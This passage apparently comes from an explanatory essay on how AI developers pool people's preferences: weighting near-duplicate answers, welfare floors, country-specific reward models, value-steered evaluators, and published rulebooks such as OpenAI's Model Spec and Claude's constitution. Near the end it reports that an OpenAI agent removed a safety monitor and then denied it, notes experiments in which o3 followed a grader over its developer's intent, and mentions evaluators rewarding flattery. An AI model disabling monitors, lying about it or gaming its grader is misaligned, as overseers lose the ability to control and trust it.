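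In a test, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After the researchers added near-copies, the standard method's top-scoring topic changed from romance to art, while the weighted method's scores stayed about the same.

This was one request with simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to know how common the problem is. It could be very common, since 90% of the metaphors for time in Schaeffer and colleagues' data compared it to a river. The method also assumes that people value similar answers similarly. "Take the tablets with food" and "take the tablets without food" are nearly the same text, so software that measures similarity might treat them as copies, although only one is right.

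Weighting also cannot add a missing answer, so it works best when the answers are deliberately varied. Even with weighting, a truly different third answer can change which of two others wins, as in the earlier Borda example.

### The average user or the worst-off?

Down-weighting copies changes how much each answer counts but still pools all the annotators. A developer that records who made each choice can instead estimate preferences separately for each person or group and then decide how to combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing so.

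They measure a person's benefit, U, against what that person would get if the model picked between two answers at random. A negative U means that the model makes the person worse off than random picking would. A developer can maximize the average benefit, or it can do so subject to a floor, b, for everyone:

maximize Σ wₙUₙ, with Uₙ ≥ b for every person n

where wₙ is the person's weight. A stricter goal is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. In an invented example, a chatbot needs one standard reply to people who are grieving.

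| Reply | Secular users (70%) | Religious users (30%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular comfort only | +10 | −4 | 5.8 | −4 |
| Secular comfort and an offer to talk about faith | +8 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Secular and religious comfort together | +5 | +3 | 4.4 | +3 |

Maximizing the average selects the reply with secular comfort only. Setting a floor of zero selects the reply with the offer, which lowers the average by 0.2. Putting the worst-off group first selects the combined reply, which lowers the average by 1.4.

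Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Here, raising the religious users' weight from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough. The weighted totals become 5.4, 5.6 and 4.7, so the reply with the offer ranks first.

Protecting the worst-off can give a few people a lot of power. Suppose another 1% of users would gain 1 from the reply with the offer and lose 1 from the combined reply. The worst-off rule would then switch to the reply with the offer, leaving each religious user 3 worse off than under the combined reply to spare this 1% a loss of 1 each.

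The researchers found a similar pattern in real choices when they estimated the preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators from each annotator's own comparisons. Maximizing the average and ordinary pooled training both left some annotators worse off than random picking would have. A floor protected all of them but lowered the average, and a tighter floor lowered it more. Most of the drop came from accommodating a small number of people.

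These results depend on comparing how much different people gain. The method infers how strongly people care from how consistently they choose, so a careless annotator with strong views would count for too little. It also assumes that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of an answer's features. The researchers used 15 features.

The training method also affects whether people have a reason to lie. Under the paper's assumptions, ordinary pooled training has the same average effect as drawing an annotator at random for each request and following that person's choice. Annotators who would otherwise always choose the answer they prefer can't gain by lying, because their choice matters only when they are drawn. In the Borda example, lying helped because the top-scoring answer won outright.

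But drawing annotators at random ignores how strongly people feel, so a majority with a slight preference can outweigh a minority with a lot at stake. Maximizing the average accounts for strength of feeling but rewards people for exaggerating it, and a floor presumably rewards them for claiming to be harmed.

### Reward models for seven countries

A developer that doesn't need one answer for everybody can build a separate evaluator for each community. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It uses PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of AI answers, many of them on controversial subjects.

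The method starts with a general reward model, which represents mainstream preferences. For each country, it discards most of the comparisons on which local annotators agreed with the general model, since these add no new information about the country. It then gives less weight to comparisons on which the annotators and the model disagreed most strongly. At the basic setting, a comparison counts for 37% of its normal weight if the general model favoured the answer the annotators rejected by one point, and for 5% if the margin was three points.

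The gains were modest. The general model picked the answer that local people preferred 58.6% of the time, averaged over the seven countries. Ordinary training on each country's data raised this to 62.1%, and the new method raised it to 63.4%. The largest improvement over ordinary training was in Mexico, from 60.9% to 67.7%. With a newer and larger reward model, Tülu 3, the best version of the method scored 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training.

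Differences between countries may be partly due to chance. The researchers included countries with more than 20 respondents and kept about 15% of respondents for testing, so the smallest countries may have had only three or four in the test.

A bigger problem arises when a country's annotators and the general model disagree. The version with the best overall accuracy matched the annotators in only 29% of those cases. Keeping only the disagreements, without down-weighting the strong ones, raised that share to 63% but lowered overall accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than chance.

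Oh and colleagues regard the down-weighting as a safeguard, because a strong disagreement with the general model may be a mistake or a preference for harmful content. But it may also be the difference that matters most to the community. If Chilean annotators strongly preferred religious answers that the general model scored very low, the method would give those choices the least weight.

### Following one user's stated values

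Another approach is to use one evaluator for everyone and tell it about each user, much as a fund gives a proxy advisor a custom policy. Ghate and colleagues tested how well this works in EVALUESTEER. They gave six reward models and AI judges a description of an invented user, based on real answers to the World Values Survey, and asked which of two responses the user would prefer.

A full description contained about 200 statements of the user's values and four about style, such as a preference for short or warm answers. The best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time when given the full description, but accuracy was over 99% with only the statements relevant to the question. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly with the relevant statements.

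The gap still suggests that these models could interpret the values but had trouble identifying the relevant ones. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason before choosing improved its accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points when it had to follow values. One description included traditional views on raising children and the statement that God was not important to the user. GPT-4.1 mini first chose a religious answer, but after reasoning it chose one that acknowledged secular alternatives.

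The models also favoured style over values by about 33 percentage points when one answer matched the user's values, the other matched the user's preferred style, and the instructions didn't say which mattered more. An evaluator like this could train a chatbot to adopt a user's tone while ignoring what the user believes.

The study is from October 2025, and current models may be much better at using a long description. It also used AI-written conversations, in which each answer takes a fairly clear side. Real people are less consistent, and their stated values don't always predict which answer they will like.

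### What published rules reveal

Developers can also publish the standards their models are supposed to meet, so that people can object. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as a reason for having the Model Spec, saying OpenAI wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape".

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is based on five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide and act for themselves, and take care in its work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

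OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, so outsiders can see when it changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found that OpenAI had moved a principle about controlling side effects to a level that users can override. He also objected that OpenAI had removed passages telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and had described them as style guidance. OpenAI asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), but it is not obliged to act on the replies.

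Anthropic's constitution plays a similar role for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior" and thanks reviewers from outside the company. The document may change considerably. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to promise to at least consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to say so publicly if it overrides either.

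A published rule affects a model only through training. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to write training data and to rank possible responses. Outsiders can read the constitution but can't see those rankings or check whether they follow from it.

The hidden steps matter most when values conflict. Suppose a user asks whether a novel is ready to send to publishers, and it isn't. OpenAI's Spec includes both honesty and care, which may favour different replies. A rubric that gives five points for frankness and one for kindness would produce a different model from one with the points reversed, and OpenAI could defend either as an application of the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. Whoever writes the rubrics and instructs the annotators has to settle those cases.

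A grader can also work against a published rule. According to Mowshowitz, the Spec suggests that the model might warn a user that they could regret sending an angry email, but leave the decision to them. A reward model fitted to users' immediate reactions might score that warning below a reply that only polishes the email. Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3 suggest that when a grader rewards something different from what a company's leaders want, training can produce a model that follows the grader.

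Outsiders can still compare a released model's behaviour with the rules. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. This breaks a published rule about honesty, but only OpenAI can investigate whether a grader had rewarded such behaviour. Developers could let outsiders challenge more of the grading by publishing their rubrics and a sample of graded answers, even if they kept the reward models private.

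### Limits of tailoring

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that training by country can hide minorities within each country. Their data were also in English, even for Chile, Mexico and Israel. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, every country had many people on both sides of both contrasts. A reward model for Brazil could therefore suit the average Brazilian but fail a large share of the population.

Estimating preferences person by person avoids this, but it takes a lot of data. The median Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, which is more than most chatbot users would volunteer to make. Chatbots could infer preferences from past conversations instead, but that raises privacy concerns. Ghate and colleagues argue that this profiling should require users' permission, and that users should be able to inspect and delete their profiles.

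Even with tailoring, somebody still sets the defaults and the limits. Researchers chose the two contrasts in the survey, the features that describe an answer, and the level of the welfare floor. Many users will never change a default, just as most of the money in Vanguard's voting programme stayed with the board's or the fund's policy. The best reply is that a default is better if people can change it, and that publishing it at least shows who chose it. According to Constantin, most of the Spec's rules are defaults of this kind.

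An evaluator that predicts what each user likes may also reward flattery. The Spec says that a model may take a particular perspective if a user or developer asks for it, but shouldn't adopt one because it guesses that the user wants to hear it. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply once a model remembers a user's past conversations. For example, a user's frequent praise for a politician is not a request for favourable answers about that politician.

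If everyone gets answers that suit their values, people may also come to disagree more about the facts. Oh and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to tailor persuasion or misinformation to a region. A developer could reduce the risk by tailoring tone and emphasis while holding every answer to the same standard of accuracy. Some risk would remain, because two accurate answers can leave very different impressions if they include different facts.

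Some rules should apply to every user, whatever their values, because breaking them harms other people who have not agreed to it. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* lists things Claude must never do, including helping to make biological weapons and generating child sexual abuse material. Few people would dispute these examples, and a short list of fixed limits leaves plenty of room to tailor the AI's other behavior to each user.

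Other shared decisions are much more contentious. One dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied records people's views on which patients should receive donated kidneys. A hospital can't allocate the same kidney differently for each person, so it has to pool their views into one rule, and somebody has to decide whether that rule should favour the average or protect the worst-off.
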